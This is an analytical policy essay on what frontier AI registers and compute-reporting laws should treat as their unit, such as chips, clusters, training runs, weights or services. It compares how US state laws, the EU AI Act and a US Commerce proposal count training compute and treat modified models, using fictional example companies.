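# Which units of frontier AI regulators should define for compute reporting and third-party duties

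## What would a register of frontier AI record?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, which a few companies train at great expense and sell as chatbots, coding tools and assistants. A register is an official list in which the law requires people to record certain things, events or persons. States keep registers of land, companies, cars and pesticides, and some have begun to register AI. China announced a national register of algorithms in 2021, and providers must file basic details of the algorithms it covers within ten days of publication (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, *AI Model Registries*, 2024). New York has opened an online portal where large frontier developers are to register by 1 January 2027 (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic among these developers.

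Each scheme is built around a registrable unit, a thing, event or person that the law defines precisely enough to enter in a record and attach duties to. China chose the algorithm, and New York chose the company. The unit could also be the model, which is probably what most people would expect. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes a model as a large neural network that takes in an input turned into numbers, performs a vast number of operations on it, mainly additions and multiplications, and produces an output. This describes the finished model. Producing it takes months of work with other objects, some of them held by other companies, and a law could use any of these as its unit instead.

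### From chips to service

Suppose a fictional company, Alder, sets out to build a model called Tern. It needs AI chips, which are processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Suppose each chip performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Each of these chips therefore has a TPP of 16,000.

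Alder owns none of them. It rents from Basalt, an invented data-centre operator. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this arrangement, "remote access", as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre without receiving the hardware, software or technology behind it. Basalt may also be only one of several firms supplying the service. As Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains, a US export rule of January 2025 recognised that one party may own the data centre, another the machines, and others may provide security or use the computing power. A register of chips would therefore show who could train a frontier model but not whether anyone was doing so, and Alder might never appear in it.

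Chips stored unconnected in a warehouse cannot train a model. Basalt networks 50,000 chips so that they can work on one job, forming a compute cluster with a combined TPP of 800 million. A register of clusters would also show who could train a model, but it would list only holders who have assembled enough chips in working order to do so.

Now Alder starts a training run, a bounded computing process that sets or changes the model's weights. The weights are the learned numbers that, together with the model's architecture, determine its outputs. They begin as more or less random values. The software feeds in data, compares the model's predictions with what the data contain, nudges the weights to shrink the error, and repeats. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of their top speed for 100 days, the arithmetic is:

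50,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations

This total is the run's training compute. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as published by the New York State Senate, sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10²⁶ operations, and Tern crosses it on the fifty-eighth day. Only a register of training runs would show an official who is training at this moment. Its weakness is that runs end, leaving only the logs, the bills and whatever the run produced.

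During training, Alder's engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. There may be hundreds, and the later ones are usable models. Alder takes a late checkpoint and puts it through post-training, further rounds of training that turn a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. It then chooses one version and names its weights Tern. An entry for these final weights would record what Alder made, but would not by itself show who holds them, because weights are a file that can be copied. Alder has one copy, Basalt's machines store another, a cloud company that sells access to Tern under licence has a third, and someone might steal a fourth.

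The public can use Tern only as a deployed service, which runs the weights behind a web page or a programming interface and adds Alder's standing instructions and filters. Hadfield notes that an outside tester working through such an interface can establish little about which filters shape an answer, whether the developer has since altered the model, or even which model received the question. A register of services would at least let someone trace a bad answer to a business, but that business might not be the model's developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that companies which only use, deploy, license or host other people's models are not frontier developers under New York's act. If the cloud company serves Tern to its own customers, Alder still answers to New York as the model's developer.

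### Report, disclosure, licence, title

The word "register" also covers several legal instruments, and a unit that suits one may be useless for another.

A reporting duty requires someone to give specified facts to an authority, while public disclosure makes facts available to everyone. New York's act imposes both on large frontier developers, which it defines as those with group revenues above $500 million a year. Under the New York State Senate text, a company like Alder must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report must include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk. The company must also send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of the model, which the act exempts from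 public-records requests. The company may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, and the state publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

A licence is permission that someone must obtain before acting and that the authority can refuse. Recent US export rules have attached licences to two different units. The rule of January 2025 required one for exporting the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). A rule of November 2026 rescinded that scheme and based licensing on computing power instead. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's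 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It takes 750 of Basalt's 50,000 chips to provide 12 million TPP.

Licensing requires more from the state than reporting does. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, it needs a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria or standards for testing before release, which would take months, if not years, to establish. Licensing is also politically harder. A US executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for sharing models with federal evaluators and, as a Hoover Institution paper recounts, expressly barred reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

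A record of title is the oldest of these instruments. It shows who owns a thing or has claims over it, and third parties rely on it when they buy or lend. The only part of New York's act that resembles one is the requirement that a large developer renew its statement whenever ownership of a frontier model changes hands. But the information the act requires in the statement is about the company (its names, addresses, principal owners and contacts), and the filing provision does not make ownership of the model depend on the filing. A bank could not use the statement to find out whether Alder had already pledged Tern to another lender.

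### Registering before regulating

Hadfield gives the fullest argument for registering things before deciding what the rules should be. She defines registration as a formal requirement that a person, a piece of property or a type of good be known to a government agency in order to participate legally in a jurisdiction. Following the political scientist James Scott, she calls the result legibility. Early states could not tax land until they had maps of the plots and the names of the people who owed the tax. Before that, knowledge of the land was local and its uses overlapped. Companies were first recorded through royal charters, and today a company's registration gives the name and address at which a plaintiff can serve papers. Every car has a vehicle identification number, and makers of medical devices register their establishments and products with the US Food and Drug Administration. She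 argues that in each case the record had to exist before courts and regulators could do their work.

She argues that frontier models are unusually illegible. They have no single use that would bring them to an existing regulator's attention, and nobody, including their developers, can yet explain why they behave as they do. The most advanced models are also protected by trade secrecy. A university can buy a car and take it apart, but it cannot rebuild a frontier model to see how it works. Governments therefore know little more than what the companies have chosen to tell them, which is a poor basis for choosing rules.

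The remedy dates from July 2023, when *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that the law should require developers to describe the size, training methods, training data and known capabilities of their largest models to a national registry. In the United States, a secure office inside an existing department, possibly Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, would receive the disclosures. They would be confidential, unlike the public database in the European Union's draft AI Act of that time, and developers would not hand over the weights or the training data. Hadfield's later restatement defines size as training compute, quantity of data and number of parameters, and adds the tests the developer has run and what it knows about the risks. The threshold would be just above GPT-4, then OpenAI's largest model. Unusually, it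 was based on the limit of the state's knowledge rather than an estimate of where danger began.

Developers would have no standard to meet, but it is less clear that the scheme would stay so light. Under the 2023 plan, it would be unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, deceptive filings could lead to de-registration, and Hadfield sees suspension as an "off-switch" if serious risks come to light. An official who can remove Tern from the register because it is dangerous needs some idea of which dangers justify removal, and that is a standard even if it is set later. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, observe that regulators do not clearly distinguish registration from licensing, and that some registration regimes work like licensing. McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, want to keep the two separate, with a licence deciding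 who may act at all and a registry mostly collecting information that developers already have.

A more practical objection is that the filings may be false. Guha and colleagues warn that some claims about a model can only be checked by an in-depth audit, which the regulator may lack the power or staff to carry out. They cite the US register of clinical trials, where almost 55 per cent of the trials sampled in one study breached reporting requirements. Breaches could draw penalties of thousands of dollars a day, but officials avoided imposing them. A handful of frontier developers should be easier to monitor than thousands of trial sponsors. Still, the example is a reason not to build a register solely on developers' own reports. It also favours chips and clusters as units, since sellers or landlords have records of them too.

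Hadfield's registry would cover developers who seek to deploy a model, so it might also have no record of Tern during the hundred days of training, or for as long as Alder kept the model for its own use. Her historical examples are persuasive about the value of having a register, but they don't settle what it should record. The vehicle register gives each car its own number, while the US device database, as McKernon and colleagues describe it, uses product names, models and versions. An AI register that followed the vehicle example would have an entry for every copy of Tern's weights, whereas one that followed the device database would have a single entry for all the copies.

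Hadfield proposes a separate register for AI agents, systems that can plan and act on general instructions, for instance by signing contracts or running a website. The register is meant to provide accountability, so that if an agent breaks a contract, the other party knows whom to sue and where to send the papers, as it would with a company. A register of training runs or weights would not help, because thousands of agents acting for different people may run on the same model.

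### Six tests for a unit

Guha and colleagues argue that registration is feasible only if regulators can tell which systems meet the criteria. That is one of several requirements. A unit has to do reasonably well on six questions if it is to carry reporting duties and perhaps third-party duties, which fall on people other than the developer, such as cloud providers and buyers.

1. Can an official tell this unit from every other of its kind? A car has its number. "Tern" is only a name, and Alder can give the same name to next month's weights.

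2. Can the law say where the unit begins and ends? Alder's main run had a first day and a last day, but the post-training that followed changed the weights as well.

3. Can the people concerned measure it in advance, so that they know whether a duty applies before they act? Alder could have predicted day fifty-eight from its rental contract. New York's act relies on such forecasts, since it covers anyone who "intends to use" computing power above the threshold.

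4. Can the record follow the unit over time? Chips mostly stay in their racks for years. A copy of the weights can leave the building over a network cable.

5. Does the unit lead to a responsible person, someone whom the authority can question and, if need be, fine? Basalt answers for the cluster and Alder for the run. For a stolen copy of Tern there may be nobody within reach.

6. Can an outsider recognise it? A customer who must check that a model is registered before buying access, as Hadfield would require, has to be able to tell that the service on the screen runs the model in the record.

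## When does a training run begin and end, and what compute counts?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws under which the amount of computing used to develop a model helps decide whether its developer must report. A rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 would have applied a similar test to each training run. A run is an attractive unit to register because it takes place in known buildings and whoever pays for it can forecast its size. But engineers stop runs, return to earlier points and start again, and much of a model's ability now comes from work they do after the main run. Whether a law covers a model can therefore depend on which parts of this work an official counts.

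### Counting from the model or from the chips

Engineers estimate training compute in two ways. Both give a number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step. One method starts from the model. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters (its weights) on every piece of text, the estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The software predicts the next token by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter for each token.

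Suppose Alder follows Tern with a model called Heron, which has 5 × 10¹¹ parameters (500 billion) and learns from 2 × 10¹³ tokens (20 trillion). Its main run takes:

6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The other method calculates compute from the hardware, as in the sum for Tern, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation (the share of that speed they achieve) and the time they run. Basalt's 50,000 chips, at 40 per cent utilisation, perform about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so Heron's main run would take them about 35 days. The two methods should roughly agree for a simple run, so an official who has both figures can check one against the other.

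The two methods of counting compute depend on different companies' records. Only Alder knows the number of parameters and tokens, and it will probably regard them as trade secrets. Basalt knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, but it may not know the utilisation. From its invoices alone, it could calculate only that 35 days at full speed would come to 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is two and a half times the true figure, and it would wrongly put the run above the American threshold.

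Even honest estimates can differ widely. Many large models are not dense. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so the formula should count those rather than the total. If Heron used a tenth of its parameters on each token, its main run would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Chips also tend to perform a multiplication and an addition together, and counting the pair as one operation would halve the result. The Commerce proposal (Federal Register, 2024) specifies in a note that the pair counts as two. The Californian and New York acts refer to "integer or floating-point operations" without any such note.

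These texts also do not adjust for the precision of each operation, whereas TPP, the export-control rating for chips, does. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can often double the operations a chip performs each second, and would then reach 10²⁶ operations in about half the time, even though the chip's TPP is unchanged.

After Heron's main run, Alder puts it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. This takes another 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, much of it to generate the attempts. Alder has also used another model to write synthetic data, such as worked solutions for Heron to learn from, which took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

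6 × 10²⁵ + 3 × 10²⁵ + 2 × 10²⁵ = 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Heron passes 10²⁶ only if both additions count. Its total is 9 × 10²⁵ without the synthetic data and 8 × 10²⁵ without the reinforcement learning.

### What the legal texts add up

The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, companies had to report on any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order did not specify which computing to include, so Alder's lawyers could have argued for 6 × 10²⁵ and an official for 1.1 × 10²⁶, both with little support in the text.

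Commerce's proposal moved the test from the model to the training run. It would have covered anyone "conducting any AI model training run using more than" 10²⁶ operations. It defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", and its examples included reinforcement learning from human feedback. This definition leaves unclear whether Heron has had one run or two. If each process is a run, the largest used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, but if all the model's training is a single run, the total is 9 × 10²⁵. Writing synthetic data probably doesn't count on either reading, because the model that writes the data is not learning from it. Heron would fall below the threshold in any case, but a slightly larger model might exceed it on only one reading.

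California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, returned to the model as the unit and specified more fully which compute counts. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the total includes the first training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning", reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. New York copied this clause almost word for word when it amended the RAISE Act in 2026. The state Senate's version of Illinois SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also contained the clause, and the bill has since become law as *Public Act 104-0538*.

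Heron's training compute is therefore at least 9 × 10²⁵ operations under the California and New York laws. The total rises to 1.1 × 10²⁶ if the compute used to generate synthetic data counts, but the clause doesn't mention synthetic data. An official could argue that "shall include" introduces a list of examples, and that Alder did use this compute to train the model. Alder could answer that writing practice problems is preparation, like collecting and cleaning web pages, and that legislators named three kinds of later work and would have named this one too if they had wanted to count it. Both arguments are reasonable, and a regulator could settle the question with one sentence of guidance.

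The European Union has defined which compute counts. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A recital to the act, an introductory paragraph that guides its interpretation, says this total includes compute used for activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) build on that wording.

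| Text | Threshold | Work added to the main run | Heron's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | 10²⁶ | Not specified | Between 6 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Commerce proposal of 2024 | 10²⁶ per run | Fine-tuning, if it belongs to the same run | 6 × 10²⁵ or 9 × 10²⁵ |
| California, New York and the Illinois Senate text | 10²⁶ | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, other material modifications | 9 × 10²⁵, or 1.1 × 10²⁶ with synthetic data |
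| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Fine-tuning and synthetic data | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

In Europe, what counts as training compute makes no difference to Heron, because its main run alone uses six times the threshold. This is a reason to set a threshold well below the compute used by the models a legislature cares most about, so that disputes over what to count affect mid-sized models, where little is at stake.

The European and American texts also differ on when a run begins. The Commission treats a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, and regards later development by the same provider as part of the same model. The state acts give no starting point other than "the original training run", and set no time limit on what counts as "subsequent". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later modifications could push a model over the threshold even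 if its pre-training run did not. Suppose Alder releases Heron at 9 × 10²⁵ operations and six months later does more reinforcement learning on it, which uses another 1.2 × 10²⁵. Heron becomes a frontier model during that update, months after customers first bought access. For counting compute, a run in these states therefore ends only when the developer stops changing the weights.

### Distillation and the price of compute

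Distillation is a method of training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose Alder trains a student with 5 × 10¹⁰ parameters on 10¹³ tokens that Heron has written. Three quantities of computing lie behind the result:

- training the student, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP;
- running Heron to write the tokens, about 10²⁵, since generating text takes two operations per parameter rather than six;
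- making Heron in the first place, up to 1.1 × 10²⁶.

The student begins with fresh weights, so it is hard to call it a modification of Heron. Under the state clause it probably counts as 3 × 10²⁴, or 1.3 × 10²⁵ if synthetic data are included. It would approach the threshold only if all of Heron's past compute were counted too, yet it may have learned much of what Heron can do.

Under the first version of New York's RAISE Act, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). To qualify as a large developer, a company had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The 2026 amendment removed both tests, which brought New York into line with California and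 left distilled models to be judged by their compute.

Spending thresholds go out of date, though they are appealing because every company keeps accounts. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, in its final form covered only models that exceeded both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. The Institute for Law & AI paper notes that the second condition made no difference at the time, because a run of that size already cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the condition would have exempted models well above 10²⁶ operations. When a model can qualify under either a spending test or a compute test, as it could under New York's distillation clause, the spending test brings more models in.

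### Failed, repeated and divided runs

Suppose a hardware fault stops Tern on day 40 and the last checkpoint dates from day 38. Alder reloads the checkpoint and repeats two days' work. If regulators count every operation the chips perform, the repeated work adds 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations to the run, or about 2 per cent. It adds nothing if they count only the operations that produced the final model, because the final weights depend on the same tokens as they would have without the fault.

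The gap widens when training goes wrong. If Tern's error begins to climb on day 30 and the engineers return to the checkpoint from day 10, they discard twenty days of work and 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of what the finished run will take. None of the American texts has a rule for this. The words "trained using" seem to fit best with counting only the work that led to the final weights, which would exclude the discarded twenty days even though Alder's engineers learned something from them.

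There are still good reasons to include the abandoned work in the report. Basalt's records will include it, and an official could not reconcile them with a filing that left it out. A developer allowed to omit failures would also have a motive to label more of its work as failed. One workable rule would be to count toward the threshold the compute used in every step from the starting weights to the released ones, and to have the developer report the discarded compute separately.

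Models developed from the same checkpoint on the path share the compute that produced it. If Alder takes Tern's checkpoint from day 80 and develops two models from it, each has a history of about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, though the chips performed them only once. A register of models should show the figure twice, and a register of runs should show it once. Anybody who adds up the entries needs to know which kind of register it is.

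A run can be divided between places or between companies, and division between places is easier to handle. If Alder trains Tern in three linked data centres, the state laws apply to the total, because their thresholds are set for each model. The total is hard to prove, though, because each landlord sees only about 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. Moving part of the work abroad would not have exempted Alder from the Commerce proposal, which covered US companies together with their foreign branches.

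The rules are harder to apply when more than one company trains a model. Suppose Alder completes Heron's main run, at 6 × 10²⁵, and an independent company called Birch buys the weights and carries out 5 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. On a natural reading of the state clause, the resulting model stands at 1.1 × 10²⁶ and is a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold to train such a model. Neither company meets that definition, so the model may have no frontier developer and therefore nobody required to report on it.

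The gap is narrower in New York, where "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", and the Illinois Senate text has the same phrase. Officials could use that phrase against two companies that agreed to split a run. It would be less useful against a company that only bought finished weights. Europe applies a separate test to those who later modify a model, based on one third of the original model's compute.

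### When the report falls due

A developer could be required to report when it plans a training run, when it starts the run, when it crosses the compute threshold or when it releases the model. Officials can do more with an earlier report, but it depends more on a forecast.

Commerce's proposal is the most detailed American attempt at early notice. Anyone covered would have had to email the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) each quarter if they were conducting a run above 10²⁶ operations or planned one within six months. Acquiring a sufficiently large computing cluster triggered the same duty. The dates were 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company had 30 calendar days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

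- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and who held the weights, and how they were secured;
- the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour;
- other matters of safety, reliability or national security.

A company had 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to reply to a request for clarification. A company with no further activity to report had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies.

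How much warning the schedule gave depended on when in the quarter a company decided to train. Suppose Alder decides in March to start training Tern on 1 May. It notifies BIS on 15 April, and if BIS sends questions that day, the answers are due two weeks into the run. If Alder instead decides on 20 April, its first notice is due on 15 July. By then Tern has been training for 76 days, having passed the threshold on 27 June. Answers to questions sent that day would be due on 14 August, six days after the run ended. Few companies plan a run of this size in under a fortnight, but one that already has a cluster might. Requiring notice at least thirty days before a run starts, in addition to the quarterly cycle, would ensure that BIS is told before training begins.

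There is no sign that Commerce finalised the proposal. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a tracker entry based on a copy from November 2024, still listed it as unfinished. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office in January 2025 (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). BIS had already collected some information through a mandatory survey in January 2024 of companies it had identified as developing advanced AI models or planning to. The revocation removed the instruction to collect the proposed reports but did not by itself remove the statutory power, because the proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, which authorises the president to demand reports for national defence.

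The state laws tie most of their reporting to a model's release. In California and New York, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The date of a public release leaves little room for dispute, but the release comes after training, so officials learn what Alder has made when its customers do. New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it may develop a frontier model, though a company that filed one last year can begin another run without telling the state.

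A duty that starts with the run needs careful wording, because no frontier model exists on day one. California and New York handle this with the words "intends to use". The Illinois Senate text omits them and defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" using enough computing power. Alder might claim that it joins this category only on day 58, when Tern passes 10²⁶. A court would probably reject the claim because it would leave "initiates" with no effect, but including "intends to use" would have avoided the dispute.

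Under the EU's AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition or of learning that its model will meet it. *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists notification among the topics the Commission's guidelines cover. The two-week rule suits compute well because developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so they normally know before training starts whether a model will meet the condition. If a developer expands its plans during training, the two weeks run from the day it learns that the model will meet the condition. However, officials cannot easily disprove a forecast that falls just below the threshold.

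### Does compute still find the important models?

This precision is of little use if compute no longer indicates which models matter, an objection Caputo makes most fully. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by pretraining them with more compute and data, and "scaling laws" let them predict roughly how much better a larger run would do. Regulators could look for the few companies able to afford such runs. By early 2025, however, several of these companies were reportedly disappointed by their latest large runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text, though Caputo acknowledges that others disagreed. Meanwhile, companies were getting striking results from "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If ability comes from this kind of reasoning, a law aimed at huge pretraining runs will miss important models and the many smaller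 firms that may build them.

Part of the objection is about drafting, and later state laws have largely fixed that part. They count reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason. A rule limited to pretraining would count 6 × 10²⁵ operations for Heron, whereas California's counts at least 9 × 10²⁵.

Even if regulators count more stages of training, compute remains an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the computing behind published models, found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February, despite being more capable. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found better returns in post-training a smaller model, and it expected the next generation to use more compute again. Epoch had to estimate because OpenAI has not published the figures, and the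 comparison covers only one pair of models. If the estimate is right, a compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5.

Inference, the computing a model uses to answer a question, is a deeper problem because it doesn't change the weights and so adds nothing to training compute. At two operations per parameter per token, Heron needs about 10¹⁵ operations to write a thousand-token answer and about 10¹⁷ to think for a hundred thousand tokens first. The longer attempt may solve problems that the shorter one cannot, and a customer with a large budget can get more out of Heron than Alder's tests revealed. No rule for counting training runs can capture this. A report could state how much inference the developer allowed when it tested the model, which would at least help officials interpret the results.

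Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute was meant only as a first filter, to pick out the models that deserve closer scrutiny. The Institute for Law & AI paper argues that compute is practical for this purpose because capabilities tend to rise with it, developers can estimate it before a run, and others can verify it. Tests for dangerous capabilities require an existing model, so developers cannot use them to decide in advance whether to report a run. The paper also concedes that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that better algorithms let developers make highly capable models with less compute.

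The reply is sound but incomplete, and it fits the European law better than the American ones. In the AI Act, exceeding 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below that figure based on factors such as its benchmark results, data and number of users. In California and New York, a model below 10²⁶ operations is outside the frontier provisions however capable it proves to be. Missing a dangerous model does more damage than including a harmless one, because closer scrutiny will clear the harmless model, while the dangerous one gets no scrutiny under that law. If compute is the only criterion, the threshold should therefore be low and the first duty light, perhaps no more than a short notice. An early version of SB 1047 instead added any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would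 have kept pace with better algorithms, but it required developers to predict benchmark scores for models they had not yet trained.

Any threshold a legislature sets will need revising. The Commission can amend the European threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only make recommendations to the legislature. The department must consider three criteria that are sensible for anyone writing such a definition: whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

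## When does a modified model become a new model?

The compute thresholds apply to "a model", but the word is vague in ordinary use. When OpenAI published GPT-3, the name covered eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. By 2024, McKernon and colleagues put the number of models that could be called GPT-3 at fifty or more. One set of weights can also have several names. Alder sells Heron under that name, a cloud company may resell it under its own brand, and a legal research assistant may be Heron with a page of standing instructions.

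A register has to distinguish between things that can share a product name. A version is one set of weights that the developer has released, such as the Heron that customers could buy on 1 March. A family is a group of versions with a common name or origin, and the developer largely decides what belongs in it. A derivative model is made by changing, merging or imitating an earlier model. An AI system is a model plus whatever makes it usable. A recital to the EU's AI Act, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives a user interface as an example of what a model needs to become a system.

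Any of these can change while the others stay the same. If Alder rewrites Heron's standing instructions, the system behaves differently although its weights are unchanged. If Alder stores the weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), nearly every number in the file changes, but customers may notice nothing. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares the problem to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced every plank, and concludes that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. Legislators and regulators have to choose a point that suits the law's purpose. So far they have tried added compute, "substantial modification", and a change in what the model can do or how dangerous it is.

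### Added compute

The final version of SB 1047, the vetoed Californian bill, had a separate test for fine-tuned models. As quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, it would have covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The developer would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of fine-tuning. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure. At the prices of the time, neither that figure nor the bill's $100 million condition for newly trained models would have exempted anyone.

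The European Commission uses a proportion instead. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The threshold is a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. Training Heron, which has 500 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, while a model a tenth of the size needs a tenth as many. A fixed number of operations would treat these two modifications differently even if they changed the models equally.

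Suppose Alder also sells the weights of a model called Plover, which took just over 10²⁶ operations to train. Birch adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations of training, and another company, Cedar, adds 4 × 10²⁵. The European threshold is a third of Plover's compute, or about 3.3 × 10²⁵, so Cedar becomes a provider and Birch does not. The result would have been the same under SB 1047, because its threshold is close to the European one for a model of Plover's size. But the European threshold rises with the parent model's compute. For a parent trained with 10²⁷ operations, it is 3.3 × 10²⁶, more than ten times the threshold in SB 1047.

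Cedar's duties then depend on whether Plover is presumed to pose systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers need only document their own changes and new training data, which is accurate for ordinary models. But the law already presumes that Plover poses systemic risk, and under the guidelines the same presumption applies to Cedar's version. Cedar must therefore also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties, including risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

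Modifiers who do not know the original figure and cannot estimate it use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model poses systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² if it does not. Under this fallback, Birch is a provider too. It has a strong reason to ask Alder how much compute Plover took, but Alder may regard the figure as a trade secret and has little reason to disclose it.

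Even a modifier who is told the original model's training compute may not know whether it has crossed the threshold. The Commission allows a provider's estimate of training compute to be wrong by up to 30 per cent of the reported figure. Alder could report 1.4 × 10²⁶ for Plover in good faith. A third of that is 4.7 × 10²⁵, so Cedar would conclude that it was below the threshold.

The guidelines also apply the one-third threshold to "the modification" and have no rule for adding up several. If Birch adds 30 per cent to Plover's compute and sells the result to Cedar, which adds 30 per cent to the compute of the model it bought, the final model has used about 1.7 times Plover's compute, but neither company has passed the threshold.

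None of this applies to Alder, whose own later training counts as part of the same model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, notes that the one-third threshold binds only downstream companies. Alder could double Plover's training and still have the same model in European law, whereas Cedar has a new one after adding 40 per cent. This difference makes some sense as a rule about who is responsible, though none as a definition of a model. Alder must keep Plover's documentation current and its risks under review for as long as the model is in use, so a second registration would add little, while nobody is yet responsible for Cedar's changes. The Commission also suggests looking at who controls the weights. A customer who fine-tunes Plover through Alder's interface never holds them, so Alder may count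 as the modifier.

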